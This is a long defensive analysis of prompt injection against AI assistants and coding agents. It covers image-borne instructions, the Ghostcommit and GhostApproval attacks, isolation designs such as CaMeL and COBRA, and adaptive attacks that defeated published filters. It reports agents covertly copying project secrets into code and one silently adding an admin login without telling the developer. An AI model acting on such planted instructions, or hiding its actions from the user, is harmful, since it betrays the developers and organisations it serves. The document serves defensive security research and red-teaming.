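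The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and that the attack success rate on a Gray Swan test after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. If the 129 scenarios are a fair sample, the result is still consistent with about 2.3% of similar scenarios being vulnerable. The 2.0% rate can't safely be compared with Astra's 8.5% because the attacks and safeguards may have differed.

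Results from computer-use tests come closest to a success rate for attacks through images. But as with the browser agents in VPI-Bench, the planted text may also reach the model through a page's code, and a combined rate doesn't show which route worked. These tests also don't cover other image inputs, such as a photographed receipt or a picture attached to a message.

VentureBeat found no published injection test for Google's Gemini 3.x models. A team building on Gemini 4 would need to check whether Google has since published one, and whether it tests images separately from text.

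Developers also release models faster than outsiders can test them. Goel reported in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that Anthropic launched the two newer models in November 2026, seven weeks after Opus 5.5. The newest commercial models tested in *Repeat-After-Me* were at least one generation old when the paper appeared. A red team that has kept its goals, budget and attack software from the last paired test can rerun both versions of the test on a new model within days, and doesn't have to guess from a published average whether pictures are still easier to attack with.

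## Finding whether the model, the design or ordinary software is at fault

A paired test can show that a hostile picture makes the mail assistant forward a payroll file, but not what the company should repair. The model followed a stranger's instruction. The designers gave an assistant that reads strangers' mail the ability to open and send payroll files. An ordinary software bug, such as a filter that skips attachments, may also have contributed. The theft may have required all three, which is one reason security specialists can blame different things for the same attack.

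### Three explanations of the cause

In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the weakness is inherent to language models. He contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a field on a web page and the database runs it. Keeping commands and entries apart solved that problem for databases. A language model only predicts the next token from the tokens before it, so it has no such boundary for a fix to enforce.

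David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that has privileges and can be tricked into using them for someone who has none. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy. He calls language models "inherently confusable" because they have no built-in distinction between instructions and data, and training, detection and special markings for untrusted text only add one on top. These measures make a successful attack less likely, but some risk remains. If that risk is unacceptable for a product, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

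This argument is based on how models work, and David C makes it cautiously, saying there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. It explains well why every developer still reports some successful attacks, but not why the same method in *Repeat-After-Me* succeeded much more often on some models than on others.

Others blame what designers connect to the model. Two security companies took this view of Ghostcommit, a July 2026 attack on coding assistants. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) concludes that the coding tool and its permissions, more than the model alone, make the attack possible. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* blames toolmakers for leaving images out of their security reviews.

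The best argument for this view is that a model's output is just text until some software acts on it. A model that can't reach the payroll files can't leak them, whatever it outputs. A designer can also remove a connection with certainty, while nobody can guarantee how a model will respond to every input. David C agrees with the practical conclusion and recommends safeguards that don't depend on a model. He cites a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's.

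Design is a weaker explanation when the model's answer itself does the harm. The hidden text in Feldman's résumé needed no tool or private data, because the attacker only wanted a recommendation to hire. The designer could have prevented that only by not letting the model judge résumés.

Developers who train models to resist injection think training can reduce the vulnerability. Their main idea, which Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI set out in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), is to teach the model to give the operator's instructions priority over the user's, and both priority over text from web pages or tools. Progress between models supports their view. In OpenAI's tests, for example, attacks succeeded less often against GPT-6 Astra than against GPT-5.6 Sol. Both are language models with the weakness that David C describes, so that weakness can't explain the difference, and training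 probably explains much of it.

If a model refuses an instruction in typed text but follows it in a picture, its training may have covered pictures less well. The security firm DeepKeep says it found this behavior in 2026 in models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to IT-Online's *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (2026), a developer in one of DeepKeep's tests asked for a basic information page on a website. Hidden instructions in an image made the model also add a login system with administrator credentials, without telling the developer.

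DeepKeep sells protection against such attacks, and the article gives no success rates. The company's evidence also mixes two possible causes, the model and the scanner that extracts text from images. Skewed lettering defeated the scanners, although the models could still read it, and more training for the model wouldn't correct that weakness in the scanner. To separate the two causes, a red team would have to turn the scanner off and give the model the same words as text and as an image.

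These explanations conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different parts of the same chain:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{reaches model}) \times P(\text{model follows} \mid \text{reaches}) \times P(\text{takes effect} \mid \text{follows})$$

David C claims that the middle factor, the chance that the model follows a hostile input, can't be brought to zero. Training reduces it, and design can bring one of the other two factors to zero for a particular action. Suppose a hostile picture always reaches the model, the model follows it once in 100 times, and users approve half of the resulting actions. The chance of harm is then 0.5%, and it would be zero if any one of the factors were zero.

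People disagree about whether the rate at which attacks on the model succeed can ever be low enough, given that an attacker can keep trying. A company might accept a low rate for an assistant that suspends an account after a few suspicious messages, but not for one that reads email from anyone.

### Changing one layer at a time

A red team can get further by experiment than by arguing about the cause in general. It takes an attack that works, changes one layer of the system, keeps everything else the same and runs the attack again. For the mail assistant, the changes might be these:

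| Layer | Change to try | Who could make it permanent |
|---|---|---|
| File-handling software | Update the program that opens attachments | Whoever maintains or installs that program |
| What the model receives | Leave out text that a person wouldn't see | The maker of the harness |
| Model | Use a version with more training against injection | The model's developer |
| Permissions | Remove access to payroll files | The company that deploys the assistant |
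| Approval screen | Show the actual recipient and file | The maker of the harness |

The team should use the same hostile picture throughout. If it revised the picture after each change, it couldn't tell whether the new layer or the new picture had caused a different result. Once the team knows which layers matter, it can let the attacker adapt to see how much protection each change really gives.

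The team can also replace the model with a short script. If the script outputs a request to send a payroll file to an outside address and the harness carries it out, nothing outside the model would have prevented the theft. If the attack succeeds even when the script does nothing, the fault is in ordinary software.

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) explains that most agents on GitHub, the code-sharing site, read a page's raw Markdown source rather than the formatted version. The source can include text that the page doesn't display, so a project's maintainer may not see everything the maintainer's agent reads. Passing the model only the displayed text would change the design while keeping the model fixed. This should stop hidden instructions but would not stop visible ones.

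*GitInject* (2026) shows that a permission setting can fully block one of an attacker's goals but do little against another. The paper examines agents that automatically review code changes proposed by outsiders. GitHub offers two settings for starting such a review. The first withholds the project's stored secrets when the change comes from an outsider's copy of the project, and the second makes them available. An attack that stole an access key for Gemini worked only under the second setting. Under the first, an attacker could still influence the agent's verdict or steal the temporary token that the review uses. The first setting was designed to stop outsiders' code from running with the project's privileges, but here the agent has those privileges and an outsider only has to write text that the agent reads.

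Whatever the team changes, it needs to measure the outcome the same way each time. In *Beyond the Payload* (2026), the attacker's goal is always to steal data through a coding agent, and only the location of the malicious code varies. The code is either directly in the file that the agent will read or deeper in the project and called by that file. Each run uses an isolated container, where a mock server records any data that leaves. A language model separately judges whether the agent warned the user or refused.

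The second measurement matters because an attack can fail without the model resisting it. If nothing leaked and the agent gave no warning, the agent may never have opened the hostile file, in which case the run doesn't show whether the model would have resisted. A team testing pictures should likewise log whether each picture reached the model, and at what size.

If changing one layer stops an attack, the attack depended on that layer, but it may have depended just as much on others. The attack on the mail assistant might fail if the model were better trained, and it might also fail if the assistant had no access to payroll files. Choosing whether to call the model's training or the file access "the cause" is then partly a decision about which is easier to change and which change is more dependable.

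The effect of one layer can also depend on another. Suppose model A leaks the file in harness 1 but not in harness 2. Harness 2 might block the attack for any model, or it might contain instructions that only model A follows reliably. To find out, the team has to run model B in both harnesses as well.

### Ghostcommit: the same model in different tools

On 11 July 2026, Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga of the ASSET Research Group, at the University of Missouri–Kansas City, published Ghostcommit, an attack that exploits the way coding assistants read a project's rules. An outsider proposes a change that adds a harmless-looking rules file and a picture containing instructions, and someone accepts it. Days later, a developer asks a coding assistant for a routine feature. The assistant reads the rules, opens the picture and copies the project's passwords and keys into the new code in disguised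 form. If the developer publishes the code, the attacker can recover the passwords and keys. Antipov (2026), in *Загрузил PNG с котиком, потерял все пароли проекта*, adds that the researchers notified the makers of the affected tools before publication.

The researchers tried the attack on several combinations of coding tool and model. Hyrax's *Ghostcommit and HalluSquatting* (2026), a post by a company that sells code review, puts the number at eleven but names only these ten:

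| Coding tool | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Composer-2, GPT-5.5 | Leaked the secrets |
| Antigravity | Claude Sonnet, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Leaked the secrets |
| Antigravity | Claude Opus | Wrote the secrets into the code, then recognised the deception and deleted them |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.7 | Refused |

Hyrax's *Ghostcommit* (2026), a later post, reports ten runs each, with a leak in every run in Cursor and Antigravity and a refusal in every run in Claude Code. The cleanest comparison is Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers ran in both Cursor and Claude Code. If the tool made no difference, ten leaks in one and none in the other would be a coincidence of about one in 90,000:

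$$\frac{2}{\binom{20}{10}} = \frac{2}{184{,}756}$$

The harness clearly mattered for this attack, but ten refusals are a small sample. Even if the attack worked 26% of the time in Claude Code, about one in 20 tests of ten runs would still produce only refusals. All the runs also used essentially the same trick, so they are weak evidence about other attacks.

Hyrax concludes that the vulnerability is not in the model, but the experiment doesn't establish that. According to Malwarebytes, Sonnet read the same rules in Claude Code as in the other tools and refused, explaining that it would be inappropriate to take the secrets out. The model made that decision itself, so it was evidently able to recognise the attack, yet it failed to do so in Cursor. One could reasonably argue that training was at fault because the model had learned the right response but didn't apply it everywhere.

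The comparison also does not show which part of the harness was responsible. Cursor and Claude Code may give the model different standing instructions, label the picture differently or offer different tools. Anthropic makes both Claude Code and the Claude models, so it may also have trained the models on tasks in that harness. Hyrax lists Claude Code only with Anthropic's models, so it is unknown whether GPT-5.5, which leaked the secrets in Cursor, would have refused in Claude Code.

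A red team could narrow this down by changing one component at a time. It could start with the harness in which Sonnet 4.6 leaked the secrets and replace its standing instructions with those from the other harness, keeping the tools and the picture the same. If the model then refused, the wording of the instructions would explain much of the difference. If it still leaked the secrets, the team could next change how the harness delivers the picture.

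Claude Code's refusals don't make it safe from prompt injection in general. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* demonstrates a different injection, spread through a software library's source code, that let an attacker run programs through Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and newer models.

The Ghostcommit researchers found stronger evidence about design when they tested CodeRabbit and Cursor's Bugbot, two AI tools that review proposed changes before anyone accepts them. Cyber Security News' *New Ghostcommit Attack Hides Malicious Prompts in Images to Exploit AI Agents* reports that both tools immediately flagged an instruction to steal the secrets as a severe problem when it was in plain text. Neither raised an alarm when the instruction was in a picture, even when the picture also contained the words "malicious prompt injection".

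CodeRabbit's default settings exclude such image files, so its failure can't be due to the model's judgment, because the model never received the images. More training wouldn't help until the tool sent them. The research group built its own reviewer, which does examine the images. According to Hyrax, it caught 49 of 50 attacks and raised no false alarms on 30 legitimate changes. A better reviewer is therefore feasible, but this one differed from the commercial reviewers in more than one respect, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from examining the images.

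Better tools also help only where people use them. In a study of 6,480 proposed changes from 300 active public projects, 73% of the accepted changes had received no substantive review from a person or a program. Part of the cause was therefore the way projects accept contributions, rather than the model or the coding tool.

### When a new file type brings an old kind of bug

In a video application that Microsoft's red team examined, the fault was in an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a media-processing program, which let a crafted upload reach the company's internal systems. The harm occurred while FFmpeg was processing the file, so the attack didn't depend on the model following any instructions. It would still have worked if a script had replaced the model, and updating FFmpeg would have stopped it without any change to the model.

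The flaw still belongs in an assessment of the capability. A text-only version of the application would have had no reason to open strangers' videos with FFmpeg, so accepting video exposed the old bug to attackers. A red team that sent only hostile instructions would probably have missed the bug, because finding it requires checking the versions of the programs that open each new file type.

One of the operators' two fixes, updating FFmpeg, removes the known flaw. The other, isolating FFmpeg from the network, is a design change that also limits what an attacker could do with undiscovered flaws in FFmpeg.

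Model faults and ordinary software faults often occur in the same product. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes a public assistant that diagnosed reported software problems. The testers, who had access to its code, found that an attacker could put instructions in a report that the assistant would process but human readers would not see. When a report contradicted the project's actual code, the assistant often treated the report as correct. Separately, weak safeguards in its terminal tool, which runs commands, let an attacker run code on the platform hosting the assistant.

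Repairing the terminal would protect the host, but the assistant would be just as easy to trick. Training the assistant to resist attacks would still leave a dangerous terminal for the next attacker who got past the training. A third problem was that the assistant replied in detail even to failed attempts, which helped attackers refine their attacks. They could practise in a private project and then use the finished attack on a valuable one. Shortening the replies would require only a small design change, not a new model.

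The image-shrinking attack also has two causes. The product shrinks pictures, which lets an attacker hide an instruction in them, and the model follows that instruction. If the product stops shrinking pictures, the attacker can no longer hide the instruction this way, but the model may still follow it when it is visible.

### Who has to fix it, and what vendors accept

Where the fault lies determines who can fix it. A company that deploys an assistant can change its permissions today, but it can't retrain someone else's model, and it may have to wait for the maker of the harness to correct an approval screen. If the red team reports only that "prompt injection succeeded", each party can reasonably assume that another will deal with it.

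Where the fault lies also determines whether a patch can end the problem. Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Amp Code* describes a coding assistant that could leak information through the images it displayed if an attacker had planted instructions in a source file. Its maker, Sourcegraph, received the report on 14 June 2025 and quickly fixed the flaw. Like Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak, the patch blocked one way for data to leave. An attacker can still plant instructions in a source file, and the model may still follow them, so the same attack could work again if Sourcegraph adds another way for data to leave. Chaikin and Sahib similarly regard indirect prompt injection in AI browsers as "a systemic challenge" rather than a series of separate bugs.

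Security teams are used to tracking flaws through CVE, a public register in which an entry usually names a product and its affected versions. This works well for an outdated copy of FFmpeg but badly for Ghostcommit, which depends on a combination of model, coding tool, reviewer settings and project habits to succeed. NSFOCUS notes that the attack doesn't rely on any specific CVE vulnerability. A company that checks only the register could therefore find nothing wrong and still be exposed.

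Vendors don't always agree that a reported weakness is a vulnerability. One such dispute concerns GhostApproval, an attack that the security firm Wiz published on 8 July 2026. It uses a symbolic link, a file that points to another file, so that writing to the first changes the second. The Hacker News' *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code* (2026) explains that a hostile project can contain a link that looks like a harmless settings file. When the developer asks a coding assistant to set up the project, the assistant requests permission to edit the settings file, but the edit changes a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer. Wiz presented the attack as research, with no sign that anyone had used it in a real attack.

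Six products were affected, and their makers responded differently:

| Product | Response by the time of publication |
|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | Fixed, with a CVE entry |
| Cursor | Fixed, with a CVE entry |
| Google Antigravity | Fixed, with a CVE entry pending |
| Augment | Acknowledged, not yet fixed |
| Windsurf | Acknowledged, not yet fixed |
| Claude Code | Disputed by Anthropic, although current versions show a warning |

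Anthropic told Wiz that the scenario was "outside our threat model". The developer had trusted the folder at the start of the session and then approved the edit, so the company considered the decision the developer's. Anthropic added that Claude Code's warning about symbolic links had shipped in early February, before Wiz's private report, as routine hardening and not as a fix.

The argument for this is serious. Every product has to stop protecting its user at some point, and a project a developer has decided to trust can often do harm in other ways, such as through scripts that run when the developer builds it. If toolmakers treated everything a trusted project can do as a vulnerability, the word would be much less useful.

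Wiz objects that the approval was not informed. In its test of Claude Code, the model's reasoning correctly identified the file the link led to, but the approval box named only the harmless one, so the developer approved a different edit from the one the tool made. This considerably weakens the second half of Anthropic's argument, because approving an edit settles who is responsible only if the box describes that edit correctly. The first half, about trusting the folder, depends on how much a single decision to trust should cover, which the two companies dispute.

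By the same test, the fault was in the harness. The model had the right information, so better training would not have helped, but the harness did not pass that information on. In Windsurf, the harness wrote the file before showing the buttons to accept or reject the change, and Augment showed no dialogue. Wiz recommends three changes, all of them ordinary programming: tools should find the link's true destination before asking, flag any write outside the project folder, and change nothing until the user has agreed.

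Whether a vendor accepts the label affects how quickly a fix arrives and whether customers hear about it, but someone who opens a hostile project faces the same danger either way. A red team whose company uses one of these tools should run the test on its own installed version. If the tool still writes outside the project without a clear warning, the company can confine it to a container with no sensitive files.

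## Restricting, isolating or removing a capability

Once a red team has traced the payroll theft to its causes, it has to recommend whether the company should refuse image input altogether or keep it and limit what an attacker can do with a malicious image. Some restrictions close an attack path completely, while others only make it harder to use, which may be enough if the company has little to lose.

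Most restrictions apply the principle of least privilege, which is that every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out this principle in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Least privilege doesn't prevent mistakes or break-ins, but it limits the damage they can do.

Limiting access to what a job needs is harder for an assistant than for an ordinary program, because the assistant's job changes with every request. Summarising a picture doesn't require payroll files or outgoing mail, but answering a question about someone's pay might require both. If the company gives the assistant one login that covers every possible job, an attacker can use a hostile picture to exploit all of that access. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a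 system without establishing what it is authorised to do there.

The table applies the main options to the mail assistant with image input. Of the six attack paths against this assistant, two start from an image and three end with the assistant sending mail.

| Option | Paths it closes | What remains | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse image input | Both paths from pictures | The four paths from text | Typing out what a picture shows |
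| Read only approved senders' pictures | Both paths, for everyone else's pictures | Pictures that approved senders forward | New customers' pictures go unread |
| Block sending while a stranger's content is open | All three paths to sent mail | Document edits and wrong answers | Sending replies by hand |
| Isolate the model that reads | Any path that needs a step the user didn't ask for | False content in a step the user did ask for | Fewer finished tasks, more computing |
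| Ask before sending | None | All six, three of them harder to use | Interruptions |
| Filter pictures or train the model | None | All six, some of them harder to use | False alarms and some lost detail |

### Refusing pictures or choosing whose to read

Refusing image input is the only option that restores the earlier attack surface exactly, provided that nothing else in the system reads images. It makes sense when users would gain little from image input, but users who would gain a lot may find a way around the refusal. For example, an employee who can't attach a screenshot might copy its text into the chat, and the model would then receive a stranger's words as if the employee had typed them.

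The company could instead let the assistant read pictures only from colleagues and established suppliers. The harness would check the sender before passing anything on, so a stranger's picture would never reach the model, however persuasive the text in it. But the sender isn't always the author. The check would let through a customer's photograph forwarded by a colleague, or a picture sent by an attacker who had taken over a supplier's mailbox.

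### Removing an exit or private data

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's lethal trifecta into a design rule. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

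The third property is broader than Willison's because "change state" includes actions such as deleting a file or booking a flight. If a task requires all three properties, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or the developer has to find another reliable check.

Meta's main example is a mail agent much like the one in this assessment. A spam message contains instructions to collect private mail and forward it to the attacker. The agent's developers can stop this by removing any one of three properties. They can let the agent read mail only from trustworthy senders, keep private data out of its reach, or let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

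The properties can also change during a session. An agent might start by researching on the open internet without access to private data. It could then move to internal systems if the harness first permanently switched off its outside communication. The agent may have read a hostile page by then, but it could no longer send anything out.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because it covers harmful actions as well as data theft. Posting as simonw (2025), he soon objected to the accompanying diagram, which marks untrustworthy input combined with the ability to change state as safe. He argued that this combination can do harm even without access to private data or sensitive systems, and that an exception for it would spoil the rule's simplicity.

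The online shop's assistant, which assesses photos of damaged goods, is a useful test of this objection. A customer who plants an instruction in a photo could get it to pay an undeserved refund without using any private data. Meta's rule would cover this case if the refund system counted as a "sensitive system", because the assistant would then have all three properties and need supervision. But on that reading, almost anything worth changing would count as sensitive. It is safer for a red team to ask directly what the worst change is that the assistant is permitted to make.

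Meta treats a new session, with a fresh context window, as a clean start, but notes saved to memory can carry an attacker's text into it. The harness would have to discard such notes or keep treating them as untrusted.

The rule also doesn't help much in judging the request to add image input to the mail assistant. The assistant already read strangers' messages, opened payroll files and sent mail, so it had all three properties. The rule would already have required approval for its outgoing mail, and adding image input doesn't change that. A team that wants to know what image input adds still needs the path count and the paired test.

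ChatGPT has a setting that removes exits in this way. In OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), the company presented it on 13 February as an option for a small group of people at high risk, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. It was at first available on the Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans. On 4 June, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and to Business accounts that customers manage themselves. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the current help page, lists these effects:

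| Function | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only |
| Images in answers | ChatGPT may not display them or fetch them from the web |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | No network access |
| Downloading files for data analysis | Off |
| Apps on personal and self-managed Business accounts | No live access or changes that conflict with the mode's protections |
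| Apps in workspaces run by an administrator | The administrator decides |
| Uploading files and images | Unchanged |
| Memory and image generation | Unchanged |
| Network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Unchanged |

Lockdown Mode restricts how data can leave ChatGPT but still allows most sources of untrusted input. A user can still upload an image containing malicious instructions, and the model may still follow them, but it is much less able to pass the conversation to the attacker. When ChatGPT opens a web page, it reads a copy inside OpenAI's network, so no request reaches the attacker's server. The limits on displaying images address the route that Rehberger used against both Bard and ChatGPT in 2023.

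An attacker who only wants a wrong answer, as in Feldman's résumé test, doesn't need to send data out, and OpenAI acknowledges that a malicious instruction in an uploaded file could still cause a wrong answer. Data could also leave through an app that an administrator has allowed. OpenAI advises against letting an app write anything an attacker might see. Read-only apps are less dangerous as a way to send data out, but they give an attacker more data to steal.

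OpenAI gives no attack success rates for the mode, so its case rests on the design. That is reasonable evidence of protection where a function is turned off, but weaker evidence for the combinations of functions that remain. Users of the mode get stale search results and no agent, and OpenAI says most people don't need it. On personal and self-managed Business accounts, users can also switch the mode off for a single chat, even one with a file from someone else that could contain an attack.

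### Isolating the part that reads

Removing an exit for a whole session also removes it for legitimate work. A more selective approach lets the assistant act but prevents untrusted content from determining its actions. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state a strict version of this principle in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*: once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

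Filters and training don't meet the standard of making an attack impossible, because they only make it less likely to succeed. Most general-purpose agents don't meet it either, and the researchers doubt that such agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. They propose building narrower agents. For the mail assistant, that might mean an agent that reads photographed receipts and whose only possible action is to fill in the amount field of an expense form.

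Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, had proposed dividing the work between two models. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues, a group that included researchers at Google DeepMind, developed this into a system called CaMeL. TechSpot describes its parts: a privileged model that plans, a quarantined model that reads, and an interpreter that runs the plan. Suppose a user tells the mail assistant, "Send the warehouse the delivery date from the supplier's latest picture." A system of this kind would proceed as follows:

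1. The planning model sees the user's request but not the mailbox. It writes a short program that finds the supplier's latest message, gets a date from the picture and mails that date to the warehouse.
2. The interpreter runs the program. When it reaches the picture, it asks the reading model for a date. The reading model has no tools and no memory.
3. The interpreter records that the date came from the supplier's picture, and it keeps this label attached wherever the program uses the date.
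4. Before sending the mail, the interpreter checks the recipient, the contents and their labels against the company's rules. If the action breaks a rule, the interpreter blocks it or asks the user.

If the picture contains an instruction to send the payroll file, the only model that reads the picture can't send anything, and the program has no step that opens the file. The file stays where it is even if the model completely fails to resist the instruction.

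Accounts differ on how much CaMeL limits an agent's ability to complete tasks. Its developers tested it on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks that involve text and clearly defined tools. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that it completed 67% of the tasks under its strict policy, while Maloyan and Namiot report provable security on 77%. The figures may come from different versions of the CaMeL paper. Neither figure alone shows how many failures CaMeL causes, because an unprotected agent also fails some tasks. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, considered it the first real advance after two and a half years of little progress.

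The design leaves several gaps. If the supplier's picture shows the wrong date, the interpreter sends that date to the warehouse, because any date satisfies the program's request. Tallam and Miller add that a summary can contain a planted instruction, which the user may then carry out. Secrets can also leak through the program's behaviour. If a program requests a harmless web page once for every unit of a secret number, anyone who can read the server's log can learn the number by counting the requests.

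Companies also have to write and maintain a rule for every tool, and two models cost more to run than one. Tallam and Miller suggest reusing plans for common requests and replacing the reading model with ordinary software wherever the data has a fixed format. They report savings of up to half in internal tests but don't describe the tests.

#### When the agent works from screenshots

The mail assistant can plan its steps without seeing the mailbox, because its tools behave predictably. Planning is harder for a screen-reading agent, because it can't know in advance where a button will be, whether a pop-up will cover it, or whether a given click will open a tab or confirm a payment. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents by having the planner prepare for many possible screens in advance. The reading model describes the screen, a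 fixed check compares the description with the screens covered by the plan, and the interpreter follows the matching branch.

The plans became much longer, averaging about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for the AgentDojo tasks. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection, the isolated version completed 31 on the first attempt and 62 within five attempts. It also used about 1.9 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent.

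Even these plans leave the attacker some control over the agent. Almost any plan for using a website includes a step that closes the cookie notice. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The reading model returned the fake notice's position, the interpreter clicked there as planned, and the agent arrived at the attacker's website. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, because the attacker uses false content to choose among steps that the planner has already approved.

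Two extra checks each missed some attacks in tests. The first compared the screenshot with the page's underlying code. It caught the fake notice in simple banners, whose code labelled them as advertisements, but not in banners that could change their own code. The second used other models to confirm what the reading model had found. It was unreliable at telling fake cookie notices from real ones, and an advertisement with optimised pixel changes got past it even at a setting that produced many false alarms.

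Isolation still limits what such an attack can achieve. The attacker can only misuse steps that are in the plan, and has to guess what those steps are. Every plan includes closing cookie notices, but few include transferring money, and the attacker might need to cause several false readings in a row to divert a transfer.

Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) proposed a remedy for branch steering in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*. On the 74 attack cases that ordinary agents could run, branch steering succeeded 94.4% of the time against a standard agent and 89.5% against one with an isolated planner. Isolation alone therefore gave little protection against branch steering, though it remains effective against instructions to do something entirely new.

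The COBRA system attaches limits to each branch before the agent sees any untrusted content. A branch that posts a comment, for example, might permit requests to only one website. Separate software then checks the agent's outgoing web requests and tool calls, regardless of what the agent clicked to trigger them. None of the 199 attacks in the full benchmark succeeded, and COBRA kept 97% of the isolated agent's performance on tasks without an attack.

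The zero result calls for some caution. The researchers built the benchmark to test COBRA's own components, and they counted an attack as successful when it broke the limits in force. If the planner had set a limit too loosely, an attack within that limit might not have counted. They also assumed the attacker knew how COBRA works but couldn't see the plan or adapt to it.

The loss of performance is easier to measure on everyday tasks. On 361 computer tasks with up to five attempts each, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 184 as an ordinary agent and 140 when it filled both roles in COBRA, a 24% drop. Kimi K2.5 fell from 152 to 92. A small open model rose from 85 to 133 under COBRA, but only because the stronger GPT-5 did the planning.

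False content in an image remains a problem wherever the agent has to read a value from the screen. Suppose a user allows a purchase up to $50, and the shop's checkout request contains only the item's number. COBRA then has to read the price from the page, where an advertisement could show a different one. COBRA also doesn't check mail that a desktop program sends directly, because it bypasses the software that inspects web requests and tool calls. The mail assistant's owner would have to add a check for it.

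### Asking the user

A confirmation step can combine safety with full function when the requests for approval are rare, accurate and easy to judge. For example, an assistant can prepare a message but send it only after the user has checked the recipient and the attachment and approved it. In the GhostApproval case, the confirmation box showed the wrong file name, so even an attentive developer could approve the wrong edit.

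Frequent requests have a different problem, which is that most people would eventually stop reading the details. If the assistant asks for approval 40 times a day and one request in 10,000 is hostile, the user will see a hostile one about every 250 working days, after approving some 10,000 harmless ones. Saltzer and Schroeder anticipated this problem in 1975 when they asked for protection that people would routinely apply correctly. Meta lists a user blindly confirming a warning among the ways its rule can fail.

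Asking users for approval less often may therefore protect them better. Tallam and Miller propose three levels of checking for CaMeL. Reading open data would need only an automatic check. A change within the user's own files would need a quick confirmation if it involved untrusted data. Sending mail or money would need the full checks and stronger approval. They cite other work to argue that such levels preserve most legitimate tasks, but they didn't test their proposal on CaMeL.

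For the mail assistant, the harness could send replies within an existing conversation automatically and require approval only for new outside recipients or attachments from sensitive folders. An attacker already in the conversation could then receive replies that nobody approved, so automatic replies should contain no data from outside that conversation.

### Filtering inputs and training the model

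Filters and training restrict users the least, since the assistant keeps every function. But they don't remove any route of attack, and tests with old attacks can make them look much more effective than they are. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The team attacked each one with methods that could adjust after failed attempts, including automated searches that kept the best attempts and varied them. The rates below come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

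| Approach | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Add or improve instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Train the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Screen text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
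| Run a hidden test for injected instructions | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| | MELON | 95% |

RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant to stop jailbreaks, while Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and MetaSecAlign are meant to stop prompt injection. With Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, the fixed attacks that came with AgentDojo succeeded as little as 1% of the time. The reported attack success rate for MetaSecAlign on the same benchmark was 2%.

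MELON is a defence that runs the agent a second time with a neutral task in place of the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, MELON treats the call as the result of planted text. An automated search for attack text got past MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how the defence worked. When the attacker did know, the search found text that told the agent to behave normally during the neutral task, and the success rate rose to 95%.

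People did at least as well as the automated methods. More than 500 took part in an online competition, and together they defeated every defence they faced. On a subset of scenarios used to compare the two, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the participants, counted as a group, in 100%. Any one participant may have succeeded in fewer.

Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that detectors are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks, so they can be a useful part of a larger defence. Their study wasn't designed to measure the resources an attacker needs, because it deliberately assumed plenty of computing power. In the tests of detectors, the automated attacker also received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which a real product might not reveal.

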